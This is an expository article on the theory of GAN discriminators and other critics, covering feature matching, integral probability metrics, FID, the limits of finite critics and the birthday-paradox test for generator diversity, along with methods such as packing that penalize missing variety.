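# The blind spots of feature-matching critics in generative adversarial networks and reward models

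## How a critic compares two distributions, and what it leaves out

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator receives both real and generated samples and estimates the probability that each is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to better distinguish real samples from generated ones and adjusting the generator to make its samples harder to distinguish. If training succeeds, the generated samples have the same statistics as the real ones. GANs were introduced in 2014 and led realistic image generation for several years, until diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, largely replaced them.

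A critic is a learned function that compares a generator's samples with a target or scores them. Discriminators are critics, and so are reward models, which are trained on people's preferences to score a chatbot's answers. A critic bases its output on features, which are numbers it computes from each sample. A difference between two collections of samples is a blind spot if every feature has the same average in both. Training does not penalize such a difference, so the critic rates a generator with no other faults the same as a perfect one.

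### The original game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up the training as a game over a single number. Write $p$ for the distribution of real samples, $G(z)$ for the generator's output on random input $z$, $D(x)$ for the discriminator's estimate that $x$ is real, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average. The number is

$$V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

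Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise $V$ and the generator's to lower it. If the generator's samples follow a distribution $q$, the best possible discriminator outputs $p(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$. Substituting this into $V$ gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p$ and $q$, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The discriminator then outputs one half everywhere. The ideal game therefore has no blind spot, because any difference between $p$ and $q$ raises $V$ above its minimum.

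The proof assumes that the discriminator can be any function. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), a later guide to the method, points out that the proof also assumes updates are made directly to functions, whereas in practice both players are networks and the updates change their parameters, so the guarantee does not carry over. A real critic comes from a limited class of functions, so the comparison depends on how well the best function in that class can tell the two distributions apart.

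### The largest gap a class of functions can show

An integral probability metric, or IPM, makes this precise. In the form that Mroueh, Sercu and Goel (2017), in *McGan*, use, the distance between $p$ and $q$ for a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ is

$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(p,q) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \big|\mathbb{E}_{p} f - \mathbb{E}_{q} f\big|.$$

To compute the distance, we average each function in the class $\mathcal{F}$ over real samples and over generated ones, then take the largest gap between the two averages ("sup" is the maximum, or the limit that the gaps approach). Mroueh and colleagues note that this is only a pseudo-metric. Identical distributions always have distance zero, but different ones can too, depending on $\mathcal{F}$.

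One very large choice is the class of all 1-Lipschitz functions, those whose value never changes by more than the distance between two inputs. With this class, the IPM is the Wasserstein distance. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) describes it informally as the smallest total of mass moved times distance traveled needed to turn one distribution into the other. A classical theorem, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, states that this minimum equals the largest gap between averages over the class, and *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) built a training method on it. The term "critic" comes from that paper, because the function $f$ no longer classifies anything. The exact distance has no blind spot either. *Using Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for the Design of Monte Carlo Simulations* (2019) observes that its value limits how far the average of any Lipschitz function can differ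 between the two distributions.

But nobody can search all 1-Lipschitz functions, so *Wasserstein GAN* uses a neural network and clips its weights to a narrow range, which the paper calls "a clearly terrible way" to impose the constraint. Later versions impose it more gently, and the constraint does steady training. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, it neither removes mode collapse (where the generator produces only a few kinds of sample) nor guarantees that the network has found the ideal critic. Mroueh and colleagues showed that the clipped network amounts to mean feature matching, a more modest comparison.

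The derivation is short. Let $\phi(x)$ be a list of $m$ features of a sample, and let $\mathcal{F}$ contain the weighted sums $f(x) = \langle v, \phi(x)\rangle$ whose weight vector $v$ has length at most one. Averages pass straight through a weighted sum, so the gap for any given $v$ is $\langle v,\ \mathbb{E}_p\phi - \mathbb{E}_q\phi\rangle$. It is largest when $v$ points along the difference of the two averages, which gives

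$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(p,q) = \lVert \mathbb{E}_p\phi - \mathbb{E}_q\phi \rVert.$$

With this class, then, the critic compares two lists of averages. (Clipping each weight separately changes how one measures the length of the difference, and nothing else in the argument.)

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, had already used the square of this quantity as a loss for the generator:

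$$\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,\phi(x) - \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\phi(G(z)) \rVert_2^2.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the activity of a middle layer of the discriminator, which continues to train as usual. Feature matching was meant to keep the generator from overtraining against the current discriminator. It helped produce strong classifiers from few labeled images, but the handwritten digits that the generator made in those runs were easy to tell from real ones.

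Means are crude summaries, so *McGan* also compares covariances. Each critic in its second class is a sum of products of two weighted sums of features. The IPM compares the matrices $\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^{\top}]$ for real and generated samples by adding the $k$ largest singular values of their difference (roughly, the $k$ directions in which the matrices disagree most). In a two-dimensional toy problem with two clusters of real data, mean matching failed to capture both clusters. Covariance matching split into several components, one of which singled out a cluster.

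The best-known use of means and covariances is a yardstick for finished generators. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, ran real and generated images through Inception, an image classifier with fixed weights, and recorded a late layer's activity for each image. With $m$ for the mean and $C$ for the covariance of those features, the Fréchet Inception Distance is

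$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m_p - m_q \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C_p + C_q - 2\,(C_p C_q)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ sums a matrix's diagonal. Lower is better. The expression is the squared distance (of a Wasserstein type) between two Gaussian bell-shaped distributions with the given means and covariances. FID is not itself an IPM, but it discards information in the same way. Heusel and colleagues were open about this. Two distributions coincide, they wrote, only if the averages of a whole basis of functions agree; they kept the first two moments "for practical reasons". In their tests FID rose steadily as they added blur, noise, black rectangles or swirls to photographs of faces, so those two moments do catch a good deal. *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2026) accordingly recommends treating it as a practical measure of image quality, since it compares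 Gaussian approximations and never the distributions themselves.

### What a finite list of features leaves out

The blind spot of a feature-matching critic follows from the formula for the difference of averages. If $\mathbb{E}_q\phi = \mathbb{E}_p\phi$, every function in the class has a gap of zero, so the distance is zero and the critic gives the generator no signal to change. Every $q$ that satisfies these $m$ equations, one per feature, scores as well as $p$ itself. Adding a feature adds an equation, which either shrinks the set of solutions or leaves it unchanged.

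Changing the loss does not remove this limitation. *Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning* (Liu, Bousquet and Chaudhuri, 2017) studies GANs of the original kind, which train the discriminator as a classifier. It proves that if the discriminator is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant, the best generators are exactly those that match the average features, $\mathbb{E}_q\phi = \mathbb{E}_p\phi$, for any loss derived from a broad family of divergences. It also shows that if the discriminator is a neural network that learns its features, its objective is the largest value that any of a family of such weighted-sum discriminators can reach, so it still has the effect of matching averages.

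To illustrate the blind spot, suppose the real data are single numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The generator outputs $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and the critic's features are $x$ and $x^2$.

| Function averaged | Real data | Two-point generator |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x^3$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x^4$ | 3 | 1 |
| $\big\lvert\,\lvert x\rvert - 1\,\big\rvert$ | about 0.54 | 0 |

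The critic's distance is exactly zero, even though the generator produces only $+1$ and $-1$ while the real data range over the whole line. Strictly, the two distributions do not overlap, because a draw from a normal distribution has probability zero of landing exactly on either point. The Wasserstein distance between them is about 0.54. The function in the table's last row, the distance from $x$ to the nearer of the two points, attains this value because it is 1-Lipschitz and averages zero for the generator and about 0.54 for the real data. Adding $x^3$ to the critic's features leaves the critic's distance at zero, but adding $x^4$ reveals the difference, because $x^4$ averages 3 for the real data and 1 for the generator.

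However, it exposes only that fault. A generator that outputs 0 two-thirds of the time and $\pm\sqrt{3}$ one-sixth of the time each matches the normal distribution on the average of every power up to the fifth. The two first differ on $x^6$, which averages 15 under the normal distribution and 9 under the generator. In general, $n$ well-chosen outputs can match the first $2n-1$ powers, so a generator can match a longer list of powers with a few more outputs. A similar theorem holds for neural critics of limited size.

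*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) states that for any distribution with finite variance that is not a single point, some other distribution has the same mean and covariance, so the FID between the two is zero. Chen then built an artificial two-cluster set of features with the same mean and covariance as real features from CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. At 2,000 images per side, FID was 24.5 between the artificial and real sets and 24.3 between two real sets. At 25,000, the scores were 2.00 and 1.99. More data did not help FID distinguish the artificial set from the real one, but a test that uses other statistics rejected the match in all 20 trials at the smaller size. *Normalizing Flow-Based Metric for Image Generation* (2024) gives a similar example in which four Gaussian clusters drift apart while their overall mean and covariance stay fixed, and the Fréchet distance remains zero.

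*On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) gives a condition under which a critic has no blind spot. If weighted sums of functions in $\mathcal{F}$, plus constants, can approximate every bounded continuous function as closely as one likes, then $d_{\mathcal{F}}(p,q)=0$ implies $p=q$. On a compact space (closed and bounded, like the set of images with pixel values between 0 and 1), the condition is also necessary. A finite list of fixed features cannot meet it on such a space of images, because its weighted sums span only finitely many dimensions.

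An ideal neural critic whose weights are free to vary can in principle have no blind spot, even when any one setting of its weights ignores nearly everything. The network can be very small. Zhang and colleagues show that a single rectified linear unit, the most common artificial neuron, is enough. Each setting of its weights gives one function, and sums of these functions can approximate any continuous function.

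A generator with a fixed architecture cannot produce every distribution that solves the moment equations, so fewer equations may be enough to single out the right one. In *Learning Implicit Generative Models with the Method of Learned Moments*, Ravuri, Mohamed and colleagues (2018) follow the rule of thumb that the number of moments should generally be at least the number of generator parameters. That can mean 20 million moments for a standard image generator, and they used between 1.5 and 5 times as many moments as parameters. FID uses the means and covariances of 2,048 features, or about 2.1 million numbers.

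### Why a fault survives training

The critic misses the two-point generator because no weighted sum of $x$ and $x^2$ can represent the difference. *Fisher GAN* (Mroueh and Sercu, 2017) gives a formula for this kind of failure. It divides the gap between the critic's average outputs on the two distributions by the typical size of those outputs. An unrestricted critic then measures the Chi-squared distance, and a restricted one measures that distance times a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is how closely the best function in the restricted critic's class lines up with the ideal critic. In the two-point example the Chi-squared distance is at its maximum, but more training or data cannot raise the factor above zero.

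The critic also misses some faults that it could detect but has not learned to. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) explains that in the original GAN, a discriminator short of its optimum gives only a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and lowering that bound does not guarantee that the divergence falls. Scarce data have a similar effect. When Mroueh and Sercu trained a small network to distinguish two overlapping bell curves, it underestimated the distance between them at small sample sizes, and the closer the curves were, the more samples it needed.

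Even a critic that needs no training can rank models wrongly if it has too few samples. *Demystifying MMD GANs*, a 2018 study of kernel-based critics, constructs a case in which two models have true FIDs of about 1,123 and 1,115. Estimates from 50,000 samples ranked the models in the wrong order in all 100 trials, while estimates from 100,000 samples ranked them correctly every time.

A critic may also register a fault and charge very little for it. Suppose one real sample in a hundred is of some rare kind, the generator never produces that kind, and it is perfect otherwise. Writing $r$ for the distribution of the rare kind, $p = 0.01\,r + 0.99\,q$, and a line of algebra gives

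$$\mathbb{E}_p f - \mathbb{E}_q f = 0.01\,(\mathbb{E}_r f - \mathbb{E}_q f).$$

The gap is a hundredth of the contrast between the missing kind and everything else. Salimans and colleagues use a squared loss, which reduces the penalty to a ten-thousandth of the squared contrast. A slight flaw in the texture of every image can easily outweigh that, and the generator will use its limited capacity to fix the texture.

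The theoretical guarantee about single neurons has this weakness too. Zhang and colleagues bound a close relative of the Wasserstein distance by the single-neuron distance raised to the power $2/(d+3)$, where $d$ is the number of values in a sample. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a single-neuron distance of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.1 for samples of one number, but 0.997 for small color images with 3,072 values each, which rules out almost nothing. A critic that can in principle detect every difference may therefore still assign a tiny distance to two very different distributions. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a deeper network may do far better on actual photographs.

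The critic also fails to detect copying, for a different reason. In practice it compares $q$ with the training set, not with the unknown distribution the set was drawn from. A generator that memorizes its training images and plays them back at random matches their feature statistics, so its distance is zero for every class $\mathcal{F}$, however large. Enlarging the class makes the problem worse, because once the class meets the density condition, exactly reproducing the training set is the *only* way to reach zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the class must be large enough to tell distributions apart and small enough that success on the training set carries over to the underlying distribution. Detecting copies requires a different kind of check. Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, printed the nearest training image beside a generated sample and compared the two by eye.

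### Matching an average and maximizing a score

The critics discussed so far require the generator to match an average. Many others give a score that the generator has to maximize, which leads to different failures. For the standard normal data, a critic could score each number $x$ by $-x^2$, which is highest where real data are densest. The average score for real data is $-1$, and the two-point generator matches it. A generator that maximizes the score outputs 0 every time, so it scores higher than the real data but has no variety.

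Salimans and colleagues describe the same thing in ordinary GAN training. The discriminator judges each sample on its own, so nothing in its signal pushes two outputs apart, and all of them can move toward the one point that currently scores as most realistic. Retraining the discriminator lowers that point's score, and the generator's single output moves elsewhere. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that this can happen if the generator trains for too long without an update to the discriminator, and called it "the Helvetica scenario". In the ideal game, constantly retraining the discriminator leads the generator to match the data distribution rather than only seek a high score.

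The Inception Score, which Salimans and colleagues proposed for evaluation, is purely a score, computed without real images. It rewards images that a classifier labels with confidence and an even spread of labels over the whole set. Heusel and colleagues worked out that it peaks when every image belongs to a different class and the classifier is certain and correct about each. With 1,000 classes, a generator can reach the maximum by producing one clear picture per class and repeating that set. Real photographs score lower because the classifier is less certain about them. Reward models are also scores, but FID is a distance, so a generator can do no better on FID than to match the real data in mean and covariance.

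Critics also differ in whether they change while the generator trains. *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026) uses a fixed critic, training with the Fréchet distance between features, which is normally an evaluation metric. A fixed critic's blind spot stays the same, so a generator optimized hard enough against that critic can end up producing outputs whose flaws it misses. Chen optimized noise against the mean and covariance of Inception features and obtained a lower FID than for held-out photographs, although the images were still visibly noise.

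An adaptive critic trains on the generator's current samples, so its features shift toward whatever currently distinguishes those samples from real data. Ravuri and colleagues relearned their moments every 1,000 to 2,000 generator steps. When they left the moment network at random weights, with the same number of moments, the images were poor, so the number of moments did not explain the difference. How fast the critic learns relative to the generator also matters. Heusel and colleagues gave the discriminator and generator separate learning rates, reasoning that the discriminator has to pick up a new pattern before the generator can learn it, and got lower FIDs than with ordinary training on every image dataset they tried.

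A held-out critic plays no part in training and only checks the result. One version, which Chen lists among the alternatives to FID, trains a new classifier on some of the real and generated samples and tests whether it can tell real from generated among the rest. The critic's value depends on how different its features are from those the generator trained against, since a second critic with the same features has the same blind spot. It also depends on the critic not influencing training indirectly. Heusel and colleagues, for example, never gave their generators FID as a loss, but for most of their runs they used it to tune the learning rates and decide when to stop.

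## Generators with few distinct outputs that satisfy a critic of limited size

The two-point generator satisfies its critic by matching two averages exactly. A neural network can represent far more functions than weighted sums of $x$ and $x^2$, and no short list of outputs will exactly match the averages of all of them. But training only brings the averages close. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a limited number of outputs, drawn at random from the real distribution, is enough to match the averages approximately for every critic of a given size. This number depends on the size of the critic, not on how varied the real data are.

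### Neural net distance

Fix the architecture of a critic and let $w$ be the number of its adjustable weights. Each setting $v$ of those weights gives a function $D_v$ with values between 0 and 1. The neural net distance is the IPM for this class of functions:

$$d_{NN}(p,q) = \sup_{v} \big|\mathbb{E}_{p} D_v - \mathbb{E}_{q} D_v\big|.$$

If the distance is 0.01, no setting of the weights makes the critic's average output differ by more than 0.01 between real and generated samples. Arora and colleagues also analyze a version that passes the outputs through a concave function before averaging, which includes a bounded form of the logarithm used in the original GAN.

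Their main theorem concerns how well samples estimate this distance. Suppose we have $n$ samples from each distribution, with

$$n \ge \frac{c\, w \log(Lw/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $L$ limits how fast the critic's output can change as its weights change. Then, with probability at least $1-e^{-w}$, the distance between the two sets of samples is within $\epsilon$ of the distance between the two distributions.

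For one fixed setting of the critic's weights, the probability that its average output over $n$ samples differs from the true average by more than $\epsilon/4$ shrinks exponentially in $n\epsilon^2$. There are infinitely many settings, but nearby ones give nearly the same function, so it is enough to check a finite grid of about $e^{w\log(Lw/\epsilon)}$ settings, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Adding the error probabilities over the whole grid gives roughly $e^{w\log(Lw/\epsilon)-n\epsilon^2}$, which is negligible once $n\epsilon^2$ is well above $w\log(Lw/\epsilon)$. The sample average is then accurate at every grid point, and also at every other setting, because each one is close to a grid point.

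This is good news for anyone worried about overfitting, because a generator that does well against such critics on the training samples does nearly as well on unseen data. But the same argument works when we compare the real distribution with a set of its own samples. Write $\hat p_n$ for the generator that stores $n$ random draws from $p$ and outputs one of them at random. With $n$ as above,

$$d_{NN}(p,\hat p_n) \le \epsilon.$$

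About $w/\epsilon^2$ stored images, up to constant and logarithmic factors, are enough to satisfy every critic with $w$ weights to within $\epsilon$. The stored images can be any independent draws from the real distribution, including ones outside the training set. Training the critic on more real images does not help, because the critic is limited by its size.

Arora and colleagues also showed that the game can have an approximate equilibrium at such a point. It pairs a mixture of roughly $w\log(w)/\epsilon^2$ generators, each of which may produce little more than a single image, with a critic that always outputs one half. Neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing its strategy.

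The bound is loose for real networks. With a million weights and $\epsilon = 0.1$, $w/\epsilon^2$ is 100 million images, hundreds of times the size of many training sets. The corollary guarantees that this many random images are enough, but it doesn't give the smallest number that would be.

### Stronger distances that samples cannot estimate

Jensen–Shannon divergence and Wasserstein distance do distinguish $p$ from $\hat p_n$. Arora and colleagues showed this for a $d$-dimensional Gaussian with variance $1/d$ in each dimension. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the Gaussian and $n$ stored draws is $\log 2$, its maximum, because a continuous distribution gives zero probability to any finite set of points. A draw from the Gaussian has length close to 1, and two independent draws lie about $\sqrt 2$ apart. Unless $n$ is exponentially large in $d$, a fresh draw almost always lies at least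 1.2 from every stored one, so the Wasserstein distance is at least 1.1.

These distances can mislead when we estimate them from samples. If we compare $n$ samples from a perfect generator with $n$ real ones, the two sets share no points and lie far apart. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is therefore again $\log 2$ and the Wasserstein distance again at least 1.1, although the true distance is zero. A generator that replays the training set scores close to zero against that set, so it scores better than the perfect generator on any feasible number of samples. Blurring both sets with a little noise does not fix the divergence, which stays within $1/n$ of $\log 2$.

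Wasserstein GANs avoid this problem in practice only because they replace the ideal critic with a neural network. This means they use the neural net distance again, which can be small even when the generator has few distinct outputs.

### Counting distinct images with the birthday paradox

The theorem shows that generators with few distinct outputs can satisfy a critic, but it doesn't show that training produces them. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) tests whether it does. Nobody can compare hundreds of thousands of images by eye, and a generator with continuous random input never repeats an image pixel for pixel, so the paper uses the birthday paradox, which says that a group of only 23 people has a better than even chance of containing two with the same birthday.

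The test draws a batch of $s$ images from the generator and uses an automatic measure of similarity to pick out the 20 closest pairs. A person then looks at those pairs and decides whether any are duplicates. Repeating this with fresh batches gives the probability of a duplicate at each batch size. If the generator has $N$ equally likely images, that probability is about

$$1 - e^{-s^2/2N}.$$

Setting it to one half gives $N = s^2/(2\ln 2)$, or about $0.72\,s^2$. Arora and Zhang used the rounder rule $N \approx s^2$.

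They ran the test on three face generators trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, and on one generator trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 6,000 small photographs each. The face generators were DCGAN, an early convolutional design; MIX+DCGAN, a mixture of three DCGAN generators that Arora and colleagues had proposed; and ALI, which also trains a network to map images back to the generator's random inputs. The CIFAR-10 generator was a Stacked GAN, the best for that dataset at the time, and they tested each class separately.

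| Generator and subject | Batch with at least a 50% chance of duplicates | $s^2$ | $0.72\,s^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN and MIX+DCGAN, faces | about 400 | 160,000 | 115,000 |
| ALI, faces | about 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 720,000 |
| Stacked GAN, automobiles and frogs | 50 | 2,500 | 1,800 |
| Stacked GAN, cats and trucks | 100 | 10,000 | 7,200 |
| Stacked GAN, horses | 200 | 40,000 | 29,000 |
| Stacked GAN, dogs | 300 | 90,000 | 65,000 |
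| Stacked GAN, airplanes, birds, deer and ships | 500 | 250,000 | 180,000 |

By either formula, the first two face generators had fewer distinct outputs than their training set had photographs. As a rough check, the chance of duplicates rose to 90% in batches of 640 faces, which corresponds to about 89,000 distinct images, reasonably close to the 115,000 from batches of 400. For both datasets, the training photograph nearest to the duplicates was visibly different, so the generators were not copying training images.

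Arora and Zhang then trained DCGANs with eight sizes of discriminator, the largest about 64 times the smallest, and kept everything else the same. Diversity, measured as $s^2$, grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before leveling off. This is consistent with the theorem, although Arora and Zhang called the test crude.

Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in *PacGAN*, with less consistent results. They drew batches of 1,024 faces from DCGANs, and three human reviewers decided by majority vote whether each batch contained a duplicate. With discriminators of relative size 1, 4, 16 and 25, the probability of a duplicate was 1, 0.42, 0.86 and 0.65. The probability was highest with the smallest discriminator but did not fall steadily as size increased.

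The effect is clearer on an artificial task that needs no human judge. Lin and colleagues stacked three handwritten digits as the red, green and blue layers of one image, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. They then used a digit classifier to count how many combinations the generator produced. A DCGAN produced 79 on average when its discriminator was a quarter the size of its generator, and 488 when the discriminator was half the generator's size.

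### What the birthday test can and cannot establish

The formula assumes that all images are equally likely. Arora and Zhang gave a case where this assumption fails. If a generator produces one particular image 10% of the time and spreads the rest over an enormous number of others, a batch of 20 contains that image at least twice with probability 0.61. The test estimates an effective number, $1/\sum_x q(x)^2$, which is the number of equally likely images that would produce repeats at the same rate. In this example it is at most 100. Arora and Zhang reasonably reply that such unevenness is itself a failure of training, but "115,000 images" still should not be read as the total number of distinct images the generator can produce.

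The test also depends on what a person calls a duplicate. *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) notes that the visual check rules out false positives because somebody has seen each pair, but a stricter viewer would count fewer pairs. Arora and Zhang made only an informal comparison with real faces, writing that most people know several thousand others and that the only doubles among them are twins. If the automatic screen misses similar pairs, the viewer finds fewer duplicates, so a better screen could only lower the estimate of the number of distinct outputs.

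The method does not work on blurry or corrupted images. Arora and Zhang could not apply it properly to variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator, because the faces these models produced were too blurry to compare. For a generator of bedroom images, the closest pairs were mostly corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 samples. The clean pairs did not look alike.

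### Critics designed for a particular family of generators

The theorem of Arora and colleagues puts no restriction on the generator, which may store any list of images. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, replied that a critic only has to deal with the generators it will actually meet. They say that a class of critics $\mathcal{F}$ has restricted approximability for a family of generators $\mathcal{G}$ if, for every $q$ in $\mathcal{G}$ and up to constant factors,

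$$\gamma_L\big(W_1(p,q)\big) \le d_{\mathcal{F}}(p,q) \le \gamma_U\big(W_1(p,q)\big).$$

Here $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, and $\gamma_L$ and $\gamma_U$ are increasing functions that equal zero at zero. The left-hand inequality implies that a generator that satisfies the critics is also close to the real data in Wasserstein distance, so it cannot have dropped many well-separated kinds of sample. If the critic class is also small enough, a feasible number of samples is enough to estimate the distance it defines.

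The critic from the two-point example, whose features are $x$ and $x^2$, has no blind spot if the generator can produce only normal distributions, because the mean and variance determine a normal distribution. Bai and colleagues prove a general version of this for exponential families, in which a fixed list of averages determines each distribution.

Critics made of a single rectified linear unit give almost no useful guarantee for images when the distributions are arbitrary. For Gaussian distributions with the same variance in every direction, the distance these critics measure is smaller than the Wasserstein distance by at most a factor of about $\sqrt d$, ignoring constants, which is 55 for an image of 3,072 values.

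Their main results concern neural generators. Suppose every layer of the generator can be undone, so that each image corresponds to exactly one random input. A network only slightly deeper than the generator can then compute the log-probability density of any image, and the difference of two such networks can represent $f = \log p - \log q$. For this critic,

$$\mathbb{E}_p f - \mathbb{E}_q f = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

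where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The sum is zero only when the distributions are identical, and Bai and colleagues show that, up to constants, it is at least the square of the Wasserstein distance. A generator of this kind can have exponentially many modes, and a small distance means that it has reproduced most of them.

The guarantee depends heavily on the proofs' assumptions, including that the generator family can produce the real distribution. An invertible network with bounded weights also spreads its output over the whole space, so it could not store a list of images even if training pushed it to. Bai and colleagues suggest that no invertible network could generate real image data. For the more realistic case of generators with fewer random inputs than pixels, they prove a weaker guarantee by adding noise to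 both distributions before comparing them. They add that some restriction on the generator is unavoidable, since arbitrary networks can probably produce outputs that no efficient critic can tell from random ones.

Bai and colleagues explain the missing variety in practice differently. They think the critics may be able to detect it, but training never fully optimizes them. They trained small GANs to reproduce a circle and a spiral in the plane, and at intervals trained a new critic from scratch on fresh samples. The gap this critic measured closely followed the true Wasserstein distance. They also cite anecdotal evidence that a well-trained discriminator can often distinguish a finished GAN's images from real ones. If so, those generators never reached the state that the theorem of Arora and colleagues describes, in which the best available critic is satisfied.

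The birthday test cannot show whether a generator repeats itself because the critic is too small, since it examines only the generator's outputs. The critic may have been too small to detect the repetition, or it may not yet have learned to detect it. The experiments with discriminator size do not distinguish between these explanations either, because a larger network may be easier to train.

### Critics that judge several samples together

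Part of the difficulty is that the critic receives one image at a time. The chance that two outputs coincide is $\sum_x q(x)^2$, which is quadratic in $q$. The critic's average output, $\sum_x q(x) f(x)$, is linear in $q$, so no single function $f$ makes it track that chance for every generator. To penalize a generator that repeats $N$ good images, the critic would have to distinguish those images from others, which takes a large network when $N$ is large. A critic that receives two images at once only needs to check whether they are the same.

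Salimans and colleagues built such a comparison into the discriminator in 2016 and called it minibatch discrimination. For each image $x_i$ in a batch, the network multiplies a list of features by a learned array to get a matrix $M_i$. It then measures the closeness of two images, for each row $b$ of the matrix, as

$$c_b(x_i, x_j) = e^{-\lVert M_{i,b} - M_{j,b} \rVert_1},$$

and adds up these values over the batch. The sums go into the next layer along with the image's ordinary features. The discriminator still gives a verdict on each image separately, but a generated image with many near neighbors now looks suspicious. Digits made this way were realistic enough that paid annotators told them from real ones only 52.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

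PacGAN, a simpler method from Lin and colleagues, joins $m$ images, all real or all generated, into one input, and the discriminator classifies the group as a whole. Only the input layer grows. To show why this changes the penalty, they take real data spread evenly between 0 and 1 and compare two faulty generators. One never produces anything below 0.2 and is uniform elsewhere. The other covers the whole range but produces 30% of its samples in the lower half and 70% in the upper half. Both have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the real data, meaning that the generated and real probabilities of any set of outcomes differ by at most 0.2. An ideal critic that uses this distance on single samples therefore penalizes both generators equally, but their distances from the real data differ when computed for groups of samples.

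| Samples per group | Generator that omits a fifth of the range | Lopsided generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

The first column of distances is $1-(1-0.2)^m$. Lin and colleagues prove that this is the fastest growth possible from that starting point. In general, they show that when one distribution leaves out a substantial part of the other, the distance between them lies toward the upper end of the possible range, so packing penalizes omission more heavily than a mild imbalance. The same holds in reverse when a generator greatly overproduces some kind of sample.

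Packing gives an ideal critic no new evidence, however. *ComGAN* (2023) shows that the best packed discriminator for the original GAN loss adds up the log-odds that the best single-image discriminator assigns to each image, because the samples are independent. Packing does change how heavily the loss penalizes each fault, and it may make some faults easier for a limited network to learn to detect.

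Judging samples in groups, or packing, produced large gains in experiments. On the stacked digits, a standard DCGAN produced 79 of the 1,000 combinations on average, while the version that judged pairs produced all 1,000 in each of ten runs. A Wasserstein GAN went from 314 to 928 with pairs and to 966 with groups of four. Extra parameters do not seem to explain these gains. In a separate test on 25 clusters of points, Lin and colleagues found that changing the discriminator's width made little difference, whereas packing clearly increased the number of clusters the generator reproduced.

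Minibatch discrimination gave inconsistent results in these experiments. In the standard configuration it reached only 25 combinations, fewer than the plain DCGAN, despite having eleven times as many discriminator parameters. With the two smaller discriminators it reached 264 and 837 combinations, compared with 79 and 488 for the plain DCGAN.

On faces, having the critic judge images in pairs cut the probability of duplicates in a batch of 1,024 to 0.33, 0, 0 and 0.17 for the four critic sizes. The critic probably wasn't detecting the duplicates themselves, because they would rarely appear together. If a generator has 115,000 equally likely images, a pair contains a repeat once in 115,000 times, a group of four about once in 19,000, and even a batch of 64 less than 2% of the time. More plausibly, the critic picked up some broader unevenness in the faces, or the change improved training in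 general. Comparing a few images at a time is a strong check on a generator with a hundred outputs, but it becomes weak by a hundred thousand because repeats are so rare.

### Diversity in later generators

The duplicate counts are for generators from 2016 and 2017, and later designs are much larger and better trained. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, compared several of these later designs with real images. Their main measure, the Vendi score, uses the similarity between every pair of images in a set to calculate an effective number of dissimilar items. The score is 1 if all the images are identical and equals the number of images if none resemble each other.

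On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, real images scored 2,534 for diversity. Among the GANs, BigGAN (2018) scored 1,655, StyleGAN-XL (2022) 2,210 and GigaGAN (2023) 2,174. Two diffusion models scored 2,280 and 2,155. StyleGAN-XL's gap from real images was proportionally wider for faces, where it scored 344 and real photographs scored 513. Real images were at least as diverse as generated ones whichever of four image networks supplied the features.

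Diffusion models also fall short in diversity, so a weak critic cannot be the whole explanation. Farnia and colleagues suggest that the training data is another cause. They prove that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, rises with the number of samples. A finite training set therefore tends to score as less diverse than the distribution it came from, and a generator fitted to that set can be less diverse too. Retraining StyleGAN-XL on less of ImageNet had a large effect.

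| Training data | Vendi score | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 2,203 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Half | 1,432 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| One tenth | 255 | 0.42 | 0.93 |

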